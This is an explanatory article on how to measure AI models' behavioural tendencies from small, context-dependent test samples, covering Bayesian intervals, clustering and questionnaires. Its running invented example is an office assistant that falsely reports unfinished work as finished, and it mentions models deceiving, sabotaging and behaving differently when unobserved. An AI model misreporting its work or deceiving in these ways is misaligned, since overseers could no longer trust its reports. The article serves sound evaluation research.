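# Evaluating the behavioural profiles of AI models from limited, context-dependent samples

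## What does a behavioural profile say about an AI model?

A behavioural profile of an AI model is a set of claims about how the model tends to act, such as whether it flatters users, takes risks, hides its errors or oversteps its instructions. Each claim covers a stated range of situations. Evaluators build profiles by recording what the model does in test situations. They can test only a small part of the situations it will meet in use, and models often behave differently when the situation changes, so the main difficulty is deciding how far a result applies beyond the situations tested.

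Developers publish such claims in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a new model. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) describe these reports as full of claims about what models can do and tend to do, and cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The claims also have a regulatory use in the European Union. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, commit to evaluating the tendencies of their most powerful models and describing them to the Commission's AI Office before release. Government institutes that test models also supply evidence, and the Code lists the International Network of AI Safety Institutes among the bodies whose findings a developer may have to consider. The Code still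 gives more weight to abilities than to tendencies, since a developer who sorts models into tiers of risk must define the tiers by what a model can do and may add what it tends to do.

### The parts of a test

A language model takes in text and continues it one short piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Most assistants also receive a system prompt, a block of instructions and background information that comes before the user's first message.

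A scenario is one test situation with its instructions, documents and tools, and a run is one execution of that scenario. For tasks with many steps, the model needs a scaffold, which is software that sends it prompts, carries out its commands and returns the results. A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether the run shows the behaviour being tested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) advises against using a judge from the same family as the tested model, because models tend to favour output like their own.

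Suppose a company has built an office assistant from a language model, and an evaluator wants to know whether it reports unfinished work as finished. She writes 12 scenarios, four each in spreadsheet work, document editing and data entry. Each job is impossible to complete, for example because a file is missing or a password has expired. She runs each scenario five times, and the judge finds that the assistant announced the job as done in 6 of the 60 runs. To decide how far this result supports the claim that the assistant "misreports its work 10% of the time", she needs to settle what a tendency is before she turns to the statistics.

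### Tendencies, abilities, single acts and motives

A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of a system that can write malicious code on request but never does so otherwise. A test of its coding skill would not show whether it writes such code unasked. Evaluators also measure the two differently. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) associates capabilities with what models do when pushed to the limit, and propensities with what they do by default.

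Describing what a model does "by default" works better for flattery than for sabotage, where an evaluator may care most about the worst case. The European Commission's glossary applies elicitation, meaning technical work to bring out the full range of what a model might do, to propensities as well as capabilities. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary runs and in 40% of runs under the most tempting prompts anyone could devise. Both figures are true of the model, but a profile that gives only one will mislead unless it says which one it is.

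Researchers have not settled on a list of propensities. The Code names ten, including discriminatory bias, lawlessness, collusion with other AI systems and "lack of performance reliability", though the last seems at least as much a lack of ability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers test materials for 28, from risk aversion and the standard personality traits to values such as tradition and security. Most are borrowed from human psychology, sometimes along with its fine distinctions. For example, the battery has separate scales for the need for power and for power as a value. The team concedes that nobody has yet shown whether this distinction holds for artificial agents.

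A single act is not enough evidence for a claim about propensity. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a work on capability testing, notes that one failed item can result from an unstable generation, an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that reads the answer. It treats such a failure as an observation and makes a diagnosis only once similar cases accumulate. The same caution applies to conduct. If the scaffold wrongly indicated to the office assistant that a file had been saved, the judge would record a false report that the assistant could not have avoided. Still, a single genuine instance shows that the behaviour is possible in that scenario, and if the behaviour is grave enough, this may be all that a decision requires.

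A count of false reports does not show why an assistant made them, so calling the assistant "dishonest" adds an assumption about its motive. Six false reports could come from an assistant that loses track of its task list, one whose training rewarded confident summaries, or one that in some sense aims to conceal failure. These explanations are worth investigating because they lead to different predictions. For example, a checklist might correct the first assistant's behaviour but leave the last one's unchanged.

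A measured tendency can easily be confused with ability. A small model might deceive nobody in a hundred scenarios because it cannot keep a false story consistent, and its record would look the same as that of a capable model that stays truthful even when it has an incentive to deceive. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt or an intervention inside the model can bring out, from absent ones, which require further training. An evaluator can apply this distinction by instructing the model to deceive an opponent in a harmless game. If the model still fails, the absence of deception in the original scenarios reflects inability at least in part, and does not indicate what a more capable successor would do. If it deceives well when instructed but never otherwise, the absence of deception is evidence about its propensity.

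A model may also refuse for two different reasons. It declines to explain how to make a toxic gas, and it declines to translate a contract from a language it handles badly. If an evaluator adds these refusals together and calls the model "cautious", the score doesn't measure any single tendency. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, find this fault in much current testing, where scenarios differ in difficulty and the score mixes propensity with capability or with refusal mechanisms. Their remedy is to write easy items, so that lack of skill rarely decides the outcome. Another remedy is to change one feature at a time. The evaluator keeps the contract but switches to a language the model knows well, then keeps the chemistry question but makes the substance harmless, and sees which refusal disappears.

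### What the model would do

Voudouris and colleagues base their account of measurement on this kind of controlled change. They treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions, which are stable properties that consist in what a thing would do under certain conditions. A wine glass sitting untouched in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if somebody struck it hard enough. Likewise, saying that the office assistant has a low propensity to misreport is a claim about what it would do if, for example, the deadline had passed and nobody was going to check.

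Voudouris and colleagues write the quantity to be measured as p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour, π is the features of the situation that influence it, and θ is the properties of the system under test. The evaluator holds the system fixed, varies π, and records how the probability of v changes. The result is a curve, or a surface if several features vary, whereas ordinary tests give one average. For a capability, the relevant features are demands, such as the number of steps in a calculation. For a propensity, they are incentives, such as whether the user offers a moral justification, whether the user seems vulnerable, or whether anyone appears to be watching. On this account, the refused contract depends on a demand and the refused chemistry on an incentive.

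One objection to averaging a model's results compares it to measuring the temperature of tea without a thermometer. Someone dips eight improvised indicators into the cup, including marked tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five respond, so the person records the temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the score also depends on which indicators happened to be in the kitchen. A related objection applies to red-teaming, the practice of trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour. A successful provocation does not show whether the behaviour needs such contrived pressure or would occur in many ordinary situations.

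Evaluators cannot yet do everything this account requires. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that no mature theory identifies the features that matter for AI systems, and they compare the field to early thermometry, which made progress with wrong theories of heat. They also hope to infer how a system would behave in situations too dangerous to stage from how it behaves in safe ones, as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. This works only if the safe and dangerous situations share the features that drive the behaviour, and they describe finding such features as the main scientific challenge.

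Demands and incentives are also harder to separate in practice than in the definition. An assistant can report unfinished work as finished only when some work is unfinished, so harder jobs create more opportunities for a false report even if the inclination stays the same. The invented scenarios make completion impossible for this reason. If the assistant had properly finished 40 of the 60 jobs, the same six false reports would have come from 20 opportunities, a rate of 30% rather than 10%. The paper's own illustration has a different problem. It is presented as measuring a propensity for honest answers, but it counts how often the system gives disallowed advice. A profile should therefore state the behaviour that the judge counted, whatever the propensity is called.

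Even without a full theory, the dispositional reading explains why a rate must be reported with the range of situations it covers. Suppose the office assistant misreports in 2% of runs when its instructions mention that a reviewer will open the files, and in 18% when they do not. A test with equal numbers of each gives 10%. If three quarters of the scenarios mention a reviewer, the result falls to 6%, and if a quarter do, it rises to 14%, although the assistant has not changed. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues raise the same problem with single propensity scores, which change with the mix of situations in the test. A usable claim would be something like "in short office tasks with a missing input and no mention of review, the assistant reported completion in 18% of runs". Applying that figure to week-long software projects would be a prediction that needs separate evidence.

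### Which thing has the profile?

"The model" may mean the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. It may also mean the weights with a particular system prompt, or a whole product with content filters and search tools. Each of these can behave differently. Voudouris and colleagues compare the problem to testing a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass remains fragile inside the box, and an evaluator who shakes the box tests the two together. Testing the glass alone and testing it in the box are both useful, since a hard enough shake may still break the boxed glass. But it is a mistake to test the weights together with a system prompt or product and report the result as a property of the weights alone.

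The European Commission's Code uses the word "model" in two ways. In risk assessment, it generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. In comparisons between models, it means one version. Carro and colleagues propose that evaluators record the system's name and version, whether it has been fine-tuned, and the conditions under which it ran, such as its tools, computing budget and random-sampling settings.

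A persona is the character that a model presents, often because a prompt has described one. Romero and colleagues give the example of a middle-aged grocery boss who likes bowling and spaghetti. They distinguish these attributes from personality, the more general tendencies that shape how such a character comes across. Prompts can shift those tendencies too. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed the same models to adopt levels from −3 to +3 on traits such as risk aversion, then measured how far each had moved, using a mathematical model in which too much of a trait can hurt as much as too little. "This model is risk-averse" could be true under one of those prompts and false under another. Likewise, the 10% in the invented test applies only to the combination of weights, system prompt and scaffold that the evaluator ran. A second company that builds on the same weights with its own prompt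 cannot assume that the figure applies to its own system.

### Three kinds of sparseness

The office test is small in three ways. It has few runs per scenario, and in five runs a behaviour that occurs one time in five can by chance appear twice or not at all. It has few scenarios per kind of situation, so an odd phrase in one of the four spreadsheet tasks could skew the result for spreadsheet work as a whole. It also covers few kinds of situation compared with actual use, since customers may also ask the assistant to book travel or to work unattended overnight. Running each of the 12 scenarios a thousand times would fix only the shortage of runs, and adding forty spreadsheet tasks would still not test how the assistant books travel.

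A large test can still be limited in one of these respects. The battery by Romero and colleagues contains 8,376 items, about 300 for each propensity, spread over ten contexts per propensity, so it covers each context well. But every item is a choice among three written options, one language model generated them all, and the contexts come from high-risk fields such as financial advice and cybersecurity. The battery includes no long tasks with real tools. Under the European Commission's Code, developers can address this gap and support conclusions about real use by documenting how varied the test environment is and how it differs from the real one.

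The total also conceals how the six false reports fall across the scenarios. Here are two invented patterns that give the same 10%:

| Pattern | False reports in each of the 12 scenarios (out of 5 runs) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 of 60 |
| Spread out | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 of 60 |

In the concentrated pattern, the assistant misreported in all five runs of one scenario and in one of the 55 other runs (under 2%). If every run had the same 10% chance of misreporting, the chance of it happening in all five runs of a given scenario would be 1 in 100,000. Something about that scenario almost certainly matters. Perhaps its instructions end with "confirm when complete", and the assistant obeys the wording. The evaluator should read the transcripts and test variants of the scenario with and without the suspect phrase. Until then,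 she should record that misreporting was rare except in one scenario, where it happened in every run, and that nobody knows how many other situations resemble that one.

The spread-out pattern is close to what we would expect if every run had a 10% chance of a false report, since about five of the 12 scenarios would then show at least one. This pattern gives some support to a general claim about short office tasks, although five runs per scenario are too few to show whether the six scenarios without false reports differ from the others. More scenarios of the same kinds would help most. The margin of error around the 10% is much wider when five of the failures come from one scenario, because together they may provide little more evidence about the assistant than a single failure would.

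## How much can a small number of test runs show?

The office assistant reported unfinished work as finished in 6 of 60 runs, an observed rate of 10%, but other true rates could easily have produced the same count. To find out which ones, the evaluator can start from the binomial model, which assumes that every run has the same probability p of a false report and that one run's outcome does not affect another's. These assumptions are optimistic because her runs came from only 12 scenarios, so the calculation gives an upper limit on what the 60 runs could establish.

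### From a count to a range of rates

Under the binomial model, the probability of exactly k false reports in n runs is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where p is the assistant's true rate of false reports and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The probability of exactly six false reports in 60 runs is about 17% if the true rate is 10%, about 5% if it is 5%, and about 2% if it is 20%. So if an assistant makes six false reports in 60 runs, a true rate of 10% fits best, but 5% or 20% remains possible.

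A Bayesian analysis turns these comparisons into a range. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each rate was before the test. She multiplies it by the probability of the observed count at each rate, then rescales the result to add up to 1. This gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each rate is after the test. Evaluators who know little in advance often use the Jeffreys prior, which for a rate is the beta distribution Beta(½, ½). This adds the equivalent of half a false report and half a correct one to the data. The posterior is then Beta(6.5, 54.5), and its central 95% runs from 4.3% to 19.5%.

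The posterior also helps with decisions that depend on a threshold. Here it gives a 95% probability that the true rate is above 5%, and about 52% that it is above 10%. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) argues for basing decisions on probabilities like these, because if a developer's limit is 25%, few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% risky.

Many published error bars come from a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), using the observed rate for p. For the office test, it gives 2.4% to 17.6%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. In *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examined how the formula performs with few results. They drew 100 true success rates at random,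 simulated 200 tests of each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

In the smaller tests, normal intervals contained the true value well below the stated percentage of the time, as did intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data. Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval, which is not Bayesian, came close to the stated percentage even in small tests. For 6 of 60, the Wilson interval is 4.7% to 20.1%, nearly the same as the Jeffreys interval. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal formula for tests with thousands of questions. The normal formula's error is modest for the office test but gets worse as the count approaches zero.

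### When no run shows the behaviour

Evaluators who look for serious misconduct often see none. In *Propensity Inference*, a study of unsanctioned behaviour in 23 language models, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) typically saw no cases in the first versions of their tests. With zero cases, the normal formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the evaluator had proved that the behaviour never happens.

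The binomial model gives a better limit. If the true rate is p, the probability of 60 clean runs is (1 − p)^60. This probability is 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. If the true rate were any higher, 60 clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time. For n clean runs, the limit is approximately 3/n, which gives 5% here.

Bayesian limits for the same result depend more on the prior, because the data contain no sightings to outweigh it. The 95% upper limit is 3.1% with the Jeffreys prior and 4.8% with a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. An evaluator who reports either limit should name the prior. Lowering the 4.9% limit to 1% would take 299 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. Evaluators therefore need methods for much rarer behaviour that do not depend on waiting for it to appear.

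### Why repeated runs count for less

All of these figures treat the 60 runs as independent, but five runs of one scenario share its wording, files and tools, so their results tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. If each scenario has its own true rate, ρ is the variance of those rates divided by p(1 − p), the total variance of a single yes-or-no result. It is 0 if every scenario has the same rate, and 1 if the assistant always misreports in some scenarios and never does in the others.

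The correlation ρ affects the margin of error through the variance of the number of false reports in m runs of one scenario. Each run contributes p(1 − p) to this variance. Each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of runs adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p), because the two runs tend to agree. The total is mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], whereas independent runs would give only mp(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

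With five runs in each of 12 scenarios, the limits for zero sightings become:

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | 95% upper limit after 0 of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | about 33 | about 9% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 20 | about 14% |
| 1 | 5 | 12 | about 22% |

The limits for ρ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5 are approximations. The design effect corrects the variance of an average, but a zero-count limit depends on the probability that every run is clean, which the variance alone does not determine. For example, if the scenarios' rates follow a beta distribution with ρ = 0.5, the exact limit is 10.6%. The evaluator also cannot estimate ρ from sixty clean runs, so she has to take it from a related test or report the limit for several values.

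When the runs include some false reports, an evaluator can use the data to estimate the extra uncertainty from related runs. Miller, in a 2024 report for Anthropic, recommended clustered standard errors, which add a term for results that vary together within a group. For six false reports in 60 runs, a rate of 10%, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points if the runs are independent. The clustered formula raises it to 8.0 points if five of the six false reports come from one scenario, and lowers it to 2.9 if they come from six different scenarios. However, when five come from one scenario, the 95% interval runs from about −6% to 26%, which includes impossible negative rates.

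Bowyer and colleagues tested this correction too, in simulations with five questions per group and between 2 and 60 groups. In small tests, clustered normal intervals still contained the true value less often than intended. Only the intervals from a Bayesian analysis that gave each group its own rate contained it as often as intended at every test size. The comparison somewhat favoured that analysis, because the data were simulated from the statistical model it assumed. When the researchers repeated their experiments with mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones.

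### New scenarios or more repeats?

With k scenarios and m runs of each, the variance of the overall rate is p(1 − p) × [ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/(km)]. More repeats shrink only the second term in the brackets. If the true rate is 10% and ρ is 0.5, the original 12 scenarios with five runs each give a standard error of 6.7 points. Running each scenario a thousand times reduces it only to 6.1 points, while using the original 60 runs on 60 different scenarios reduces it to 3.9.

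If new scenarios cost nothing to write, the evaluator should therefore run each one once. In practice someone has to write the documents, set up the tools and check that the task works. Let a new scenario cost c times as much as a run. The total cost is then proportional to k(c + m), and minimising the variance for a fixed cost gives

m = √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If adding a scenario takes as many resources as 20 runs, the best number of repeats per scenario is about 13 when ρ is 0.1, between four and five when ρ is 0.5, and about two when ρ is 0.8.

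This formula is only for estimating the overall rate accurately. An evaluator who runs every scenario once cannot tell a scenario that always triggers the behaviour from one that triggers it occasionally, and she cannot estimate ρ. She could start by running every scenario a few times, then decide which ones need more runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that stops sampling an item once its Bayesian interval is narrow enough, which saves runs on scenarios with consistent results. The required width needs care when the behaviour is serious, because even an interval from 0% to 5% includes both "never" and "once in 20 runs".

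Tests of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools, show how much ρ can vary. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models ten times on each of GAIA's 165 practical tasks. On most tasks, the models either passed every time or failed every time, which implies a high ρ. Results were more mixed in *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents. Its developers ran one model five times on each of 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user. The model always passed 15, always failed one, and had varying results on the other 16.

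The average quality score in *AgentLens* barely changed across the five repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. The standard deviation measures how much the score varies when the same scenarios are run again, not how accurate the score is. A new set of scenarios could change it much more.

In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents in simulated phone calls about matters such as flight rebooking, running each of 213 scenarios five times. For a subset of systems, they divided the variance in scores among scenarios, trials and judges. Trials consistently accounted for more of it than scenarios, the opposite of the GAIA pattern. On metrics computed by a fixed rule, such as whether the agent left the database in the correct state, trials accounted for 52.7% to 100% of the variance and scenarios for at most 47.3%. On metrics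 judged by a model, trials accounted for 40.4% to 80.4%, and some of the rest came from inconsistent judging.

One likely reason is that a phone call has many turns at which the conversation can go differently, and the simulated caller adds more variation. Repeats therefore add more information in such a test. But the result covers a wide range. With five trials per scenario, 60 runs would count as about 21 independent runs if the scenario share were 47.3% (a design effect of 2.9), and as the full 60 if it were zero. These tests also mostly measured whether agents succeeded, and tendencies such as misreporting may follow a different pattern.

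The evaluator can estimate ρ for her test from a pilot, but she has to allow for chance. If all 12 office scenarios had a true rate of 10%, about one of them would show two or more false reports in five runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that the spread among estimated rates combines real differences between tasks with noise from the limited number of runs. A standard correction subtracts the expected noise. It gives a ρ of about 0.83 if five of the six false reports come from one scenario. If each comes from a different scenario, it gives a value slightly below zero, which she would treat as zero.

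She also needs to check what a published ρ compares. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio to separate differences between agent configurations from run-to-run noise, so that figure would not measure how much scenarios differ. The paper also warns that pooling raw scores from several tasks inflates the ratio, because differences between tasks look like differences between configurations.

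### Partial pooling

So far the aim has been one overall rate. The evaluator may also want a rate for each scenario, perhaps to decide which one to investigate. Estimating each from its own five runs allows only six possible values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Giving all 12 the overall rate of 10% would ignore any real differences. Hierarchical models offer a compromise called partial pooling, in which each scenario's estimate draws on its own runs and on the rest of the group. A simple version has four steps:

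1. Give each scenario its own true rate, and treat its count of false reports as binomial with that rate.
2. Convert the rates to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and assume that the scenarios' log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
3. Choose priors for μ and σ.
4. Estimate μ, σ and all the scenario rates together from the full set of results.

A small σ means that scenarios resemble each other, so the analysis pulls each estimate strongly towards the group. A large σ leaves the estimates closer to the scenarios' own results. The table shows the most probable rate for two scenarios when the group's typical rate is 10%:

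| σ | Scenario with 0 false reports in 5 runs | Scenario with 5 false reports in 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 23% |
| 2 | 4% | 82% |

The pull helps when differences between scenarios are mostly noise. If six scenarios each produced one false report and six produced none, it keeps the evaluator from concluding that half of them have a false-report rate of 20% and the other half a rate of zero. It is harmful when one scenario really is exceptional. With σ at 0.5, a scenario in which the assistant misreported every time gets an estimate of 23%, and a reader who sees only the pooled figures could miss it. More runs weaken the pull, so if the assistant misreported in 50 out of 50 runs of that scenario, the estimate would rise to 74%. The evaluator should publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates to show where they differ widely.

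Avoiding pooling also has risks. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses a separate beta prior for each prompt and combines the results into an overall score. This lets evaluators direct further sampling to where it is most useful, but the effects of many separate priors can add up. If the office evaluator gave each of her 12 scenarios a Jeffreys prior, together they would add six imaginary false reports in 12 imaginary runs, raising her average estimate from 10% to almost 17%.

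### HiBayES

HiBayES, a software package from the UK government's AI Security Institute, fits hierarchical models of this kind. Evaluators can add more levels by grouping questions into subjects and subjects into broader domains. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it especially for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results per group, where they consider the normal approximation unreliable. Järviniemi and colleagues used it to study how features of a situation change the odds of unsanctioned behaviour.

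In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The HiBayES package estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Averaging over all the questions would give about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. HiBayES instead gave the two domains equal weight and put overall performance at roughly 66%. The right weighting depends on the purpose of the test.

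Luettgau and colleagues found that a beta-binomial model, which lets each task have its own success rate drawn from a shared distribution, fitted repeated attempts at GAIA tasks better than a plain binomial model. They recommend the beta-binomial model for tests of agents. It also suits the office test if a few scenarios produce most of the false reports.

Users should check the package's example priors before copying them. In the coding and reasoning demonstration, the prior for the spread between domains makes a σ above 0.2 improbable. The prior hardly mattered there because the demonstration had thousands of answers, and the two estimates stayed far apart. With five runs per scenario, the same prior would keep the estimate for a scenario that failed every time near the group rate, as in the first row of the table above. Luettgau and colleagues used a wider prior for the GAIA tasks, and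 they advise users to simulate results from their priors beforehand and check that the results look reasonable.

Their rule that two models perform equivalently if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one is also risky with little data. A model tested only a few times has a very wide interval, which could contain the intervals of many models that behave quite differently. It is safer to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then calculate the probability that the real difference is smaller.

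The evidence so far favours hierarchical models, with conditions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods and found that hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. However, a strong prior can keep an estimate stable even when it is wrong. NIST, the US standards institute, compared a related family of models with methods that use no regression. It found that well-specified models gave similar central estimates and measured uncertainty more efficiently, but relied on more assumptions about the data.

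These intervals don't account for kinds of situation that the test left out, such as travel booking in the office example. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Miller's method and HiBayES implicitly assume that the test data represent the operational profile, which is the mix of tasks a system is given in use.

### Forecasting reruns from a single trace

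Repeating long runs takes a lot of computation, so some researchers have tried to predict the results instead. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a model, called a Behavior Forecaster, to do this for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. The forecaster reads one such trace, with its prompt and answer, and estimates how likely the original model is to give the same answer again.

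The researchers ran the original model ten times on each prompt and labelled each run with the share of the other runs that reached the same answer. To build the forecaster, they copied the original model, added a component that outputs a number, and trained the whole system on these labels. Once trained, the forecaster needs only one pass through an existing trace.

The main experiments used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a fairly small open model, on math word problems, factual claims and logic puzzles. The forecaster's predictions correlated better with the measured consistency than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same traces as ordinary text. It used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computation. It also beat them on two of the three datasets for a second small model, Qwen3.5-2B. Removing the reasoning text made the forecaster less accurate, so the traces evidently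 contain information about consistency that the larger models did not extract.

The main measure was rank correlation, which shows whether the forecaster put the more consistent answers above the less consistent ones, but not whether answers with a forecast of 80% recur 80% of the time. The labels are also noisy. If an answer's true chance of recurring is 80%, a label based on nine other runs will typically be off by about 13 points. The forecaster generalised to unseen variants within one family of datasets, but it needed up to 600 more training steps, with fresh labels from repeated runs, to adapt to a new dataset.

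Levy and colleagues predicted whether short final answers would match. An office evaluator would need to predict whether an assistant will again misreport its work after a long series of actions, which is harder to label and perhaps harder to predict. Even perfect predictions would only replace further repeats of the same scenarios. With 12 scenarios and a ρ of 0.5, knowing every scenario's exact rate would provide as much information as 24 independent runs, compared with 20 for the original five repeats of each scenario.

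## Do questionnaires reveal how a model behaves?

Instead of staging 60 impossible office jobs, evaluators could ask the assistant to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a statement such as "I tell people when I have not finished a task" describes it. This would take much less work. Psychologists measure people's personality, values and attitudes to risk largely this way, using inventories that thousands of people have answered. Evaluators could give the same inventories to models and compare their scores with human ones.

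Evaluators could also borrow psychology's standards for judging a test. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), which describes an early set of psychological tests for language models, points out that researchers in psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, check whether a test is reliable (gives consistent results) and valid (measures what it is meant to measure). It also cautions that tests designed for humans may not apply to language models, and that people mostly ask models open-ended questions, which call for a different kind of answer from a rating scale.

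### The case for questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the strongest case for the method in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models two inventories, one with 300 items and the other with 44, of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They also gave the models 11 tests of related qualities, such as aggression and creativity.

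A correlation needs many respondents, and a model that answers once provides only one. The researchers therefore put every item into 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes"), five sets of instructions and five ways of presenting the answer options. Each combination served as one simulated respondent. The researchers could then check whether answers to items on the same scale were consistent, and whether the two inventories gave similar scores for the same trait and less similar ones for different traits. They could also check whether the scores related to other qualities as they do in people, for example whether agreeable respondents scored low on aggression.

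Models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, failed these checks. In the untuned Llama 2 models, the correlation between the two inventories was close to zero. Large instruction-tuned models mostly did well, and the correlation reached 0.90 for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o.

Serapio-García and colleagues also prompted four models to adopt traits at nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high, and had them write social media posts. Separate software then rated the personality expressed in the posts. The ratings correlated with the models' questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

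However, all this variation came from giving the same model different prompts. The results show that a model told to be anxious gives anxious answers to a questionnaire and also writes anxiously, but not whether GPT-4o without such a prompt is more or less anxious than Llama 2. The prompts also covered a wider range than an ordinary group of people would, which tends to raise a correlation.

### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

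Evaluators usually want to know how models differ in their default state. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested this by treating each of 56 instruction-tuned models as a single respondent. They used 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait or part of a trait. Five came from one 300-item personality inventory, for which they had answers from 20,993 people. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk, and 1,507 people had completed them.

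Their concern was response bias, a tendency to pick one end of a scale or one labelled option whatever the question says. They describe the answer of respondent i to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's level of the trait, b_i is its response bias and ε_ij is random noise. The keying k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item, where agreement indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A neurotic respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent biased towards agreement agrees with both.

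Three invented respondents show how this affects a two-item scale answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The one-directional scale consists of "I worry about things" and "I often feel nervous". The balanced scale replaces the second item with "I keep my cool" and reverses its score, so that a 5 counts as a 1.

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I often feel nervous" | "I keep my cool" | One-directional score | Balanced score |
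|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Disagrees with everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Worries | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

On the one-directional scale, the model that agrees with everything looks perfectly consistent and extremely neurotic, just like the real worrier, while the model that disagrees with everything looks equally consistent and completely calm. On the balanced scale, both score 3, the midpoint, so neither shows the trait in either direction. The equation gives the same result. It estimates the trait as the midpoint plus half the difference between the forward and reverse answers, and the bias as half their sum minus the midpoint. For the model that agrees with everything, the trait estimate is 3 + ½(5 − 5) = 3 and the bias estimate is ½(5 + 5) − 3 = 2.

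The same reasoning works for a whole group of respondents. Averaged over many items, the noise largely cancels, so a respondent's mean answer is about θ + b on forward items and 2m − θ + b on reverse items. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the correlation between the two is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means rise and fall together, and the correlation is positive. When trait and bias are independent, the correlation is

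r = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

where σ_b² is the variance of the bias and σ_θ² the variance of the trait. Rearranging this gives the bias's share of their combined variance, (1 + r)/2.

Meyer and colleagues found correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 across the five traits in people. The correlations in models ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. Response bias therefore accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Five models gave the same number to every item. Excluding those models lowered the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74.

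These percentages describe differences between models. If training had made all the models highly and equally agreeable, agreeableness would contribute nothing to those differences, and bias could account for most of them. That doesn't seem to explain the result here, because most trait estimates were near the middle of the scale.

### Why unreliable profiles looked reliable

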